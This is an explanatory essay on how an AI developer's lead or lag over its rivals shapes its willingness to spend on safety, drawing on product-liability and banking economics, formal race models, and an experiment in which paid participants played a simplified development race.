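# How competitive position shapes an AI developer's willingness to invest in safety

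## What competitive position and safety investment mean

An AI developer's competitive position is its place relative to its rivals and the size of the gap between them. Safety investment is the money, staff or computing power a developer uses, or the delay it accepts, to reduce the chance or size of harm. Whether position affects safety investment has long been a question in other industries, but it is new in AI. For example, suppose two companies finish training a model in the same month. One model is better than anything on the market, and the other roughly matches what the leaders were selling half a year ago. Each company's safety team asks for six more weeks of testing before release, and each sales team points out what the delay will cost. The question is whether the company that is ahead has more or less reason to agree to the extra testing.

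The decision matters because the developer controls much of the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. The leading company could plausibly be more or less willing to wait than its rivals. It has a valuable business to protect and some time to spare, but six weeks might be its entire lead.

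### Leaders, followers and entrants

A leader has the best product on the market, and a follower has a weaker one. An entrant is new to the market and has little record or reputation to lose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two AI firms, defines a follower as any firm strictly behind its rival, however small the gap. The size of the gap usually matters as much as the rank, since a firm one week ahead and a firm one year ahead face very different choices.

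A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability available, so the term covers close followers as well as the leader. A second-tier developer builds general-purpose models that are some months behind those of the frontier developers.

Researchers seldom observe competitive position directly, and they often use the number of competitors instead. The two are different, since a market has a leader and at least one follower whether it contains two firms or twenty. The number of firms may have its own effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. That result does not show which firm cuts corners first.

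Financial health is the other common proxy for competitive position, and it can be just as misleading. A leading developer can lose money every quarter while a follower has a rich parent company to fund it. A firm short of money may postpone safety work because it cannot pay for it, whether or not a rival is ahead. So finding more accidents at unprofitable firms does not show that followers are less safe.

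### Why a profit-seeking firm pays for safety

Suppose a $25 guard on a chainsaw saves its buyer $100 in expected injuries. Buyers who understand this will gladly pay $25 more, so the manufacturer fits the guard without any law requiring it. The example comes from Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*. Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, set out the general version. Let *x* be the level of safety, *c(x)* the cost of making one unit at that level, and *h(x)* the harm that the buyer expects from one unit. Informed buyers knock *h(x)* off the price they will pay. If the law makes the firm compensate them, they pay the full price and the firm pays *h(x)* later. Either way the firm bears

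*c(x) + h(x)*

on every unit, and it earns most by choosing the *x* that makes this sum smallest. At that point another dollar of safety prevents exactly a dollar of harm.

The number of rivals does not enter the calculation. A monopolist produces less and charges more than firms in a crowded market would, but each unit is just as safe. Competitive position can therefore affect safety only if one of the baseline's assumptions fails.

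One assumption that may fail is that harm grows in proportion to sales. Daughety and Reinganum show that when harm grows faster than use, as it may with some drugs or with losses of privacy, market structure affects the firm's choice. A more serious problem is that buyers may be unable to observe *x*. If they can't, and the firm faces no liability, it spends nothing on safety, and sensible buyers expect it to spend nothing.

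Customers can see only some of the work a developer does to make an AI model safe. They soon notice if a chatbot insults people or invents legal advice, but they cannot tell how hard the developer searched for dangerous capabilities, or whether anyone monitors the copies of the model that run inside the company. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports the view of two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that developers have many times left internal safeguards undeployed. A buyer could not tell this from the product. Developers publish system cards that report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. These cards reveal some of the hidden work, but the developers write them themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

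Buyers who cannot see safety can still see accidents, and this is where reputation comes in. Polinsky and Shavell collected some steep falls in sales:

- The painkiller Tylenol went from 35% of its market to 5% in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules.
- Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996, after contaminated juice killed one person and made sixty others ill.
- Audi's US car sales fell by 69% between 1985 and 1988 amid reports of sudden acceleration, although a US study later blamed the drivers.

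The Audi case suggests that customers punish companies for the risks they believe a product carries. They punish much less, or not at all, when harm is rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed. Polinsky and Shavell also expect reputation to matter more to firms with large sales, because these firms have more sales to lose and because reporters and regulators watch popular products more closely than, say, a local maker's space heaters. This is some reason to expect more care from market leaders, though the argument is strictly about sales volume.

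Reputation also discourages mainly harm to customers. Polinsky and Shavell observe that a pizza parlour that poisons its diners loses business, while one whose delivery cars hit pedestrians probably does not. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people other than the firm and its customers, so the firm does not count it in full. For example, a hospital that loses the use of its computers in an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the model's developer.

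Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can make a firm bear the cost of the externality, but only if whoever is liable can pay. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2004) analyses products such as guns, where the user causes the injury. Users who can pay for the damage will want a safe product, but those with few assets will not pay extra for safety because someone else bears the loss. Manufacturers then invest too little in safety. In the paper's model, making the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot corrects this incentive when users are similar, but can distort safety or sales when they differ in wealth or dangerousness.

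AI developers often sell to other companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a booking assistant. Bad advice from the assistant hurts the agencies, so they will pay a higher fee for a safer model. Competition among the agencies generally pushes their own safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. But the developer has to bargain over the fee and captures only part of the value of its safety work, so it may invest too little. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier companies neglect the research needed to investigate possible catastrophes, while fixing some more ordinary problems gives them a competitive edge.

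Regulators give firms another reason to invest in safety, since they can require tests, levy fines or stop sales. The threat of stopped sales is greater for firms with more franchise value, which is the future profit a firm would lose if an accident or penalty drove it out of business.

The idea comes largely from research on banks. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) explains it with an imaginary FirstRisk Bank that has little capital and poor prospects. Its owners lend to a risky start-up because they keep the gains if the loan succeeds and lose almost nothing if the bank fails. The start-up then becomes an industry leader and a lucrative long-term client, and the owners become cautious because they now have future profits to protect.

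To test this, Demsetz and colleagues compared each bank's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. A bank worth $520 million with assets that would cost $500 million to replace has a franchise value of $20 million. Among more than 100 US bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994, those with higher franchise value held more capital and took less risk overall. They still made risky loans but diversified them better.

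Franchise value also connects a firm's competitive position to the number of its rivals. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested the hypothesis that growing competition had reduced the value of US banks and so led them to take more risk. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the San Francisco Fed (2024) discussed how the steadying effect of franchise value is limited if depositors decide to run. An AI developer whose customers can quickly switch models may likewise have less to protect than one would expect from its current revenue.

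### Three forces that link position to safety

The leader in a race has more to lose, which is franchise value applied to competition between developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the six-week test lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by one percentage point and the delay costs either company $200 million. If the leader's future profits are worth $100 billion, the test is worth $1 billion to it, and it should wait. If the follower's are worth $3 billion, the test is worth $30 million, and it should release without testing. Neither calculation includes harm to outsiders, so even the leader may test less than society would want.

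Preemption means moving early, with less preparation, for fear that a rival will move first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms deciding when to adopt an invention. Both might do better by waiting, but if moving first brings an advantage, each has a reason to adopt slightly before the other. The planned date gets earlier until being first is worth no more than being second. When the advantage of moving first is small enough, both firms can wait. A firm with a small lead faces this pressure as much as the firm behind it.

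Gambling when behind means that a losing firm takes a risk that is bad on average, because the risk is its only chance to catch up. For example, a follower might be eight weeks behind in a race where second place is worth nothing. A careful plan would certainly gain two weeks, which isn't enough to win. A reckless plan has a 20% chance of gaining ten weeks and an 80% chance of losing five. The reckless plan loses two weeks on average, but it is the only one that gives the follower a chance to win.

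*Optimal Strategy in "Guess Who?"* (2015), an analysis of the children's guessing game, draws the same lesson for firms racing to market and adds that the trailing side should take the smallest risk that lets it catch up. Its historical example is the Soviet moon programme. After Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968, the Soviet Union launched its N1 rocket in February 1969, despite engineers' warnings that the mission would probably fail. The rocket failed catastrophically, and the Soviet Union tried again that July, 13 days before Apollo 11 launched.

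Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, derived a version of this for research laboratories. Each laboratory chooses between two lines of research, one slightly more promising than the other. If both choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them does not change. The follower therefore leans toward the less promising line, while the leader would like to copy the follower, much as the leading boat in a two-boat race shadows the one behind. Cabral's main result requires a large lead and two lines of nearly equal promise, and he doubted that it would extend simply to races with more than two players. The only risk in his model is that the research fails. Gambling becomes a safety problem when the faster route is also the more dangerous one, which is plausible for a developer that skips tests but does not follow from the model.

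These forces can pull one firm in opposite directions. A leader two weeks ahead has a business to protect, which favours running the test, and a close rival, which favours release. A follower may be tempted to gamble, unless it belongs to a large company whose other products would suffer from a scandal. A firm very far behind may reduce its effort because it no longer expects to win. Economists call this the discouragement effect, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) traces it to race models of the 1980s. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, found that patient players avoid risk when far enough ahead and seek it when far enough behind, but that under some conditions both take risks when neither has much of a lead.

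### Why other industries, and how to read their accidents

Theory alone cannot show which force is strongest, and there is little data on AI. Only a handful of companies have reached the frontier, their ranking changes within months, and the catastrophes that most worry safety researchers have not happened. Drug makers, trucking companies, food plants, airlines and nuclear operators have far longer records.

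Good management could make a firm both successful and careful, so comparing the safety of leaders and followers in those industries is not enough to show that competitive position affects safety. One remedy is to follow the same firm over time. Demsetz and colleagues did this by measuring each bank against its own average, which removed lasting differences between banks from the comparison.

A natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some firms but not others, is better still. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2019) uses one from banking. In March 2006 the Federal Reserve raised its threshold for treating a bank as small from $150 million in assets to $500 million. Banks that newly fell below the threshold received less supervision, for a reason unrelated to how well they were run.

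The usual way to analyse such an event is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose bad loans rise from 10 to 12 per thousand at the affected banks and fall from 10 to 9 at the others. The estimated effect is (12 − 10) − (9 − 10) = 3 per thousand. A before-and-after comparison of the affected banks alone would give 2, because it misses the improvement they would have shared without the event. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which nobody can check directly.

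No such method helps if the accident counts are wrong. An accident is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it. If a careful firm has 50 accidents and reports 80% of them, while a careless one has 100 and reports 20%, the careful firm will have 40 on record and the careless one 20, so the careful firm will look twice as dangerous. The rule change that Bisetti studied altered reporting as well as supervision, because small banks file annual accounts for the parent company alone, while large ones file quarterly accounts for the whole group. Deaths and crashes are harder to hide than minor violations, so they are better evidence where there are enough of them to count. The problem is worse for AI. Several platforms now collect reports of AI incidents, but a developer that searches harder for faults in its models will have more of them to disclose.

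## What race models predict for the firm ahead and the firm behind

A race model describes developers that each want to finish first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model assigns values to winning, losing and disaster, and its prediction is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Most models that distinguish a leader from a follower predict that the leader will be more careful. Their predictions differ on what happens as the follower drops further behind, and on whether greater danger makes anyone slow down.

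### Two teams that know who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that several later ones extend. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that this AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster, and everyone's payoff is 0.

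A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. Their safety levels follow in a few steps:

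1. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. If the follower lets it win, the follower can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
2. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap, so its own safety level must be below *s* − *D*. That level is also its expected payoff from winning.
3. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.
4. The leader's payoff is its own safety level, so it wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.
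5. The follower's safety level is *D*/*e* − *D*, or *D*(1 − *e*)/*e*. At any higher level, the leader could add precautions and still win, so the two choices would not be stable.

The two scores are then equal, and the leader wins the tie. Armstrong and colleagues give only the leader's formula. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) derives both formulas from a more general model, for the case in which the higher score always wins.

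With *e* = 0.5, the results for a narrow and a wide lead are:

| | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Follower's safety level | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of disaster when the leader wins | 80% | 20% |

The follower is half as safe as the leader in both races, because its safety level is always 1 − *e* times the leader's. The leader's safety level exceeds the follower's by the size of the lead, so the leader uses its whole lead for extra safety. The size of the lead matters more than rank here, since the follower in the wide race has twice the safety level of the leader in the narrow one.

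By the same logic, extra teams add danger in this version of the model because they leave the two most capable teams closer together. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is again 0.5, the average chance of disaster is two in three with two teams and five in six with five teams.

Enmity depends partly on how the winner will share its gains. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used the model to study a pledge to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. If both teams pledge half and value those causes as highly as their own profit, the enmity that affects their choices falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A leader whose lead stays at 0.1 then doubles its safety level to 0.4.

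### Adding luck, and harm from the loser

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the slightest advantage always wins. Emery and colleagues add luck to the race, which they call decisive if a small performance advantage makes victory very likely. They find that less decisive races are safer under most conditions, because cutting corners does less to improve a team's chances. But luck also adds some risk, because the follower wins more often and takes more risks than the leader.

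Luck also changes how information affects safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that when enmity between teams is high, the race is often most dangerous if everyone's capability is public. Emery and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. Public knowledge leads two firms to cut corners if they discover they are close together, but to compete less if they discover they are far apart.

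The other change is to let the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. This raises the risk because the outcome depends more on the less careful firm and each firm is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. This matters for AI if a second-tier developer's model can do serious harm without becoming the best one.

### When the leader can afford to stop

A firm in these models chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, instead lets two firms adjust their speed at any time, anywhere between a complete pause and full speed. Firms earn profits continuously. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability rises.

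The model also has a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a steady speed *g*, slower than a firm developing at full speed (speed 1). Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. This risk depends only on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, so the follower does not add to it.

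In what the paper calls the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stops until either safety or the follower reaches its position. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader gives up its lead to lower the risk to its future profits. It can do this because its rival will have the same reason to hold back once they are level.

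Whether this works depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing survives. Either firm could abandon pacing, race forever and earn more, whatever its rival did.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would generally be better off pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
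- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing survives and constant racing does not. A leader gains from a short slowdown even if its rival never slows.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, at *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain pacing. In the middle range, a leader can earn almost as much by slowing down as by racing. In one of the paper's examples, where the effective hazard is 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it races.

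The leader does not always stop, even when pacing is an equilibrium. If its models are already far above the threshold, it prefers to keep racing, because safety would take a long time to catch up and those models would go on creating risk during the pause. This prediction is uncomfortable because a developer in this position is also the one creating the most danger.

Hidden internal models make pacing harder because a firm can break the arrangement before anyone notices. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, a year after building it. With *g* = 0.5, a firm that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At moderate levels of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could reveal their internal progress through outside evaluators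 working inside the company, such as staff from METR, which tests AI models.

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same economists, a firm that stops development cannot restart, so the first to stop may stay behind for good. Both firms start level and advance at the same speed, and danger comes only from developing more capable models, not from using existing ones. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both still stop in time to limit the risk, though generally later than a monopolist would. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.

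Trust matters too, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first worsen the outcome, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. A leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has an easier decision, because it can pause while the follower catches up and start again if the follower then races past.

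### More firms and the rush to release

Several models cover the effects of growing competition without distinguishing a leader from a follower. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. When there are few firms in the race, each expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above a critical number of firms, achieving it has a negative expected value, but they still race.

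Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety.

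*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating deployment as an investment that a firm can make now or later. In what it calls the "suicide region", competition makes firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect deployment to leave them worse off. Because almost all the reward goes to the winner, greater damage from a shared catastrophe does not necessarily restrain firms. Well-designed liability can restrain them by adding a cost that each firm bears individually.

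*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical firms that can each release an AI model now or spend one period testing it first. Both may skip the test, even when a firm that releases without testing can expect a loss in the first period. Suppose, as an invented example, that each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and that a firm with no competitor earns 1 per period from a safe model and loses 4.5 from an unsafe one. A firm that releases first, alone and without testing, can expect 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 in the first period. A perfect test would avoid the loss.

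But an early release also wins customers. Suppose that if both models are safe, the firm that released first keeps 70% of the market instead of half. The chance that both are safe would be 0.64 if their faults were independent, but assume it is 0.72 because the firms use similar methods. The head start is then worth 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144, more than the expected loss of 0.1. Both firms therefore release early. They split the market and the expected loss, and each ends up 0.05 worse off than if both had waited.

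When tests are weak and the two AI models are similar, each firm may instead wait to see whether its rival's release goes wrong. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because the two firms together would earn more if both released. The firms in their theoretical model are identical, so it doesn't predict whether a firm that is behind would be more likely to wait and learn from its rival's mistakes. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe AI model before it does further harm, which would not be true of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

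### How much of the race comes from the contest

A developer may go too fast because it wants the prize for coming first, or because it bears only part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, tries to separate these two reasons. Three identical developers race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The main inputs are not measurements:

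| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed at full speed | 18 months | Assumed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Assumed, from the same scenario |
| Number of developers | 3 | Assumed, from the same scenario |
| Share of computing power used for capability research | 50% | Assumed |
| Share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner | 50% | Assumed |
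| Rate at which developers discount the future | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
| Increase in the odds of winning from arriving a month earlier | About 8% | Fitted, so that developers choose the 50% share |

If the three developers followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If they still chose separately but arriving early did not help them win, the chance would fall to 12%. Removing the advantage of arriving early would therefore achieve 91% of the reduction achieved by the common rule.

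The order of the calculation matters a great deal, however. If each developer first counts all the danger from its own research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the total. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Each reason makes the other stronger, so no single percentage describes the contest's contribution. Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce the assumed speed, so the result shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but its actual strength remains unknown.

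In this model, developers race harder when there are more of them. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but the developers offset part of the reduction by racing faster. For a similar reason, the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, would not slow the race in this model.

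### Followers that give up, try harder or gamble

Economists used older race models, which did not include disasters, to study how hard firms work. Harris and Vickers studied the discouragement effect in models published in 1985 and 1987. Suppose one firm needs two more steps to win a patent and its rival needs six. The leader can respond to any effort by the follower and still finish first, so the follower saves its money and the leader can then proceed at a comfortable pace.

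The effect of being behind depends on whether a firm knows it is behind. Emery and colleagues cite a model by Bimpikis and co-authors in which lagging firms that cannot see their rivals' progress work harder than those that know they are behind. An AI developer that hides its best model might therefore keep its rivals in a race they would otherwise abandon.

Being behind can also make a firm try harder. Emery and colleagues cite a contest model by Baik (1994) in which the weaker player puts in more effort. But neither this result nor the opposite one is about safety. A follower can try harder by hiring engineers or by skipping tests, and a firm that gives up may cut its safety budget along with everything else.

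*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) combines effort and danger in a model of two rival states whose knowledge grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy a more powerful but riskier version. A state that is very far behind does not deploy the riskier version, because even cutting corners would give it little chance of winning. A state that is closer behind will deploy it if enmity is high enough.

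If the follower is likely to deploy early, the leader may do so too, partly to stop the follower from deploying something worse. A dangerous follower that catches up no longer needs to gamble, so the risk falls. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the leader and follower are most reckless when they are level.

### Which predictions agree and which conflict

The models broadly agree that a larger reward for being first reduces safety, and that extra competitors usually add danger. They also largely agree that the leader takes more precautions than the follower. It does in Armstrong's and Emery's models, and under pacing the leader is the one that stops. But the follower's haste is harmless in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* only because the model assumes that the most advanced AI creates all the risk. If less advanced AIs can also cause a catastrophe, a careful leader is much less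 reassuring.

The models differ on whether greater danger produces restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, greater danger makes firms more cautious because both earn profits throughout the race and a disaster would end those profits. In the "suicide region", it need not make them more cautious, because a firm that loses the race has little left to protect. The first description is more plausible for now because second-tier AI developers do sell their models, but it would become less plausible if developers came to expect one decisive victory.

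The models also differ on whether one cautious firm can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's baseline, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown by one developer, and they only partly match a large one.

The models disagree most about the follower. As the gap grows, the follower becomes more careful in *Racing to the Precipice*, stops trying in the model of Harris and Vickers, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* may gamble until the gap is too wide for gambling to help. These predictions could all be right for gaps of different sizes, but the title of an experiment with a simplified AI race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), suggests that a follower can gamble rather than become more careful or give up.

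## An experiment in which people played an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who study the evolution of cooperation, paid pairs of people to play an AI race against each other for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The title overstates the evidence about falling behind. A rival's last move predicted how much risk a player took better than the player's own position did. Studies of professional athletes offer stronger evidence on position, and they don't show risk-taking rising steadily from first place to last.

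### The rules of the race

Each player took the role of a company racing another company for "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The choices also earned points, worth 2 pence each:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
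| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A player earned 1.4 points more by choosing Unsafe than Safe, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they were level.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same risk, but a player who lost the race faced none. Everyone could see both players' progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

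Suppose the maximum is 60% and the race ends after five rounds:

| Round | A plays | B plays | Points for A | Points for B | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

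A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points with the prize. But A played Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so it has a 3/5 × 60% = 36% chance of a setback and an expected score of about 69 points. B keeps 6.6 points, or 13 pence, with no risk. If B had played Unsafe in the last round, the two would have tied, each with 58 points and a 36% risk. That would have raised B's expected score from 6.6 points to 37 and lowered A's from 69 to 37.

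Over nine rounds, a player who chooses Unsafe just once can beat a rival who always chooses Safe. That choice carries a 6.7% chance of a setback, and the player earns about 103 points on average. Each player gets 59 points if both always choose Safe, but can expect only 27 if both always choose Unsafe, so trying to get slightly ahead can leave both worse off.

When the maximum risk is 90%, a player can expect more points from losing the race than from winning it. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, and the other chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe after that. After nine rounds, the second player is half a step behind and keeps 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points for certain. The winner has 118.4 points but a 90% chance of losing them, so the winner's expected score is below 12.

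### The predictions that failed

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's general taste for risk to predict Unsafe choices. They measured this by having each player pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not significantly predict behaviour in the race.

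After seeing the early results, the researchers added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Comparing this group with the 60% group gives only weak evidence that people take more risks when risks are small, because the groups played on different dates and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is statistically significant when each player counts as a separate observation, but not in regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics and allow for paired players influencing each other.

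### Copying the rival and falling behind

The findings about rivals and race position are exploratory because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their original hypotheses failed. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. The odds are the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe, so a 50% chance of Unsafe means odds of 1, and a 65% chance means odds of about 1.9.

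The rival's last move had the clearest association with a player's next choice. Among players who were roughly level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe. That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. The odds ratio is 1.8 when the regression also accounts for the player's first choice of the game.

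The evidence on position is much less clear. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by 26% in the regression that includes the player's first choice (p = 0.048). Without the first choice, the reduction is 21% (p = 0.113). At the usual threshold of 0.05, the effect is therefore statistically significant only when the regression includes the first choice.

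The association also depends on the player's own last move. Combining the published coefficients gives the change in the odds of an Unsafe choice for each step that a player is ahead:

| Moves in the previous round | Without the first choice | With the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −21% | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −4% | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +23% | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +28% | +23% |

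Players who had just chosen Unsafe were therefore more likely to do so again if they were ahead, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. This case was common, since players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. Simpler regressions, which estimate a single effect of position across all four cases, also show slightly more Unsafe play among players who were ahead, though neither estimate is significant at the 5% level.

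The preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, gives even weaker evidence. Neither position (p = 0.064) nor the rival's last move (p = 0.057) reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

It is hard to tell from this experiment how being ahead affects a player's choices, partly because players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe. Players advanced one step per round plus half a step for each Unsafe choice, so the rules guaranteed that winners played Unsafe more often than losers. A habitually reckless player will tend to be ahead and to choose Unsafe again, which could hide a real tendency for leaders to become careful. Giving a randomly chosen player a head start would separate the effect of being ahead from habitual recklessness.

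Even if followers did take more risks, they may not have been gambling to catch up. A player who expects to lose gains 1.4 points from every Unsafe choice and cannot suffer a setback, so they have a good reason to choose Unsafe even with no hope of winning.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. The four strategies were always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When they allowed for a lot of random behaviour, the simulation roughly matched how often each group chose Unsafe. None of the four strategies takes account of who is ahead, so the match gives some support to the claim that players copy their rivals but none to the claim about position.

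### What the game leaves out

A setback in this game hurts only the player who took the risk. In most theoretical race models, a disaster also hurts the rival, and an AI accident could hurt people unconnected to either company. So the experiment can't show whether players would take more care to protect others, or less care because others would bear part of the loss.

The players were also individuals playing for a prize of £2, whereas a company has managers who may disagree, customers who may leave and a business it can lose. Players earned 10 or 20 points along the way and 100 for winning, so a player in front had little to protect except the prize. They started level and usually raced for only a few rounds, so there was little chance to see whether someone hopelessly far behind gives up.

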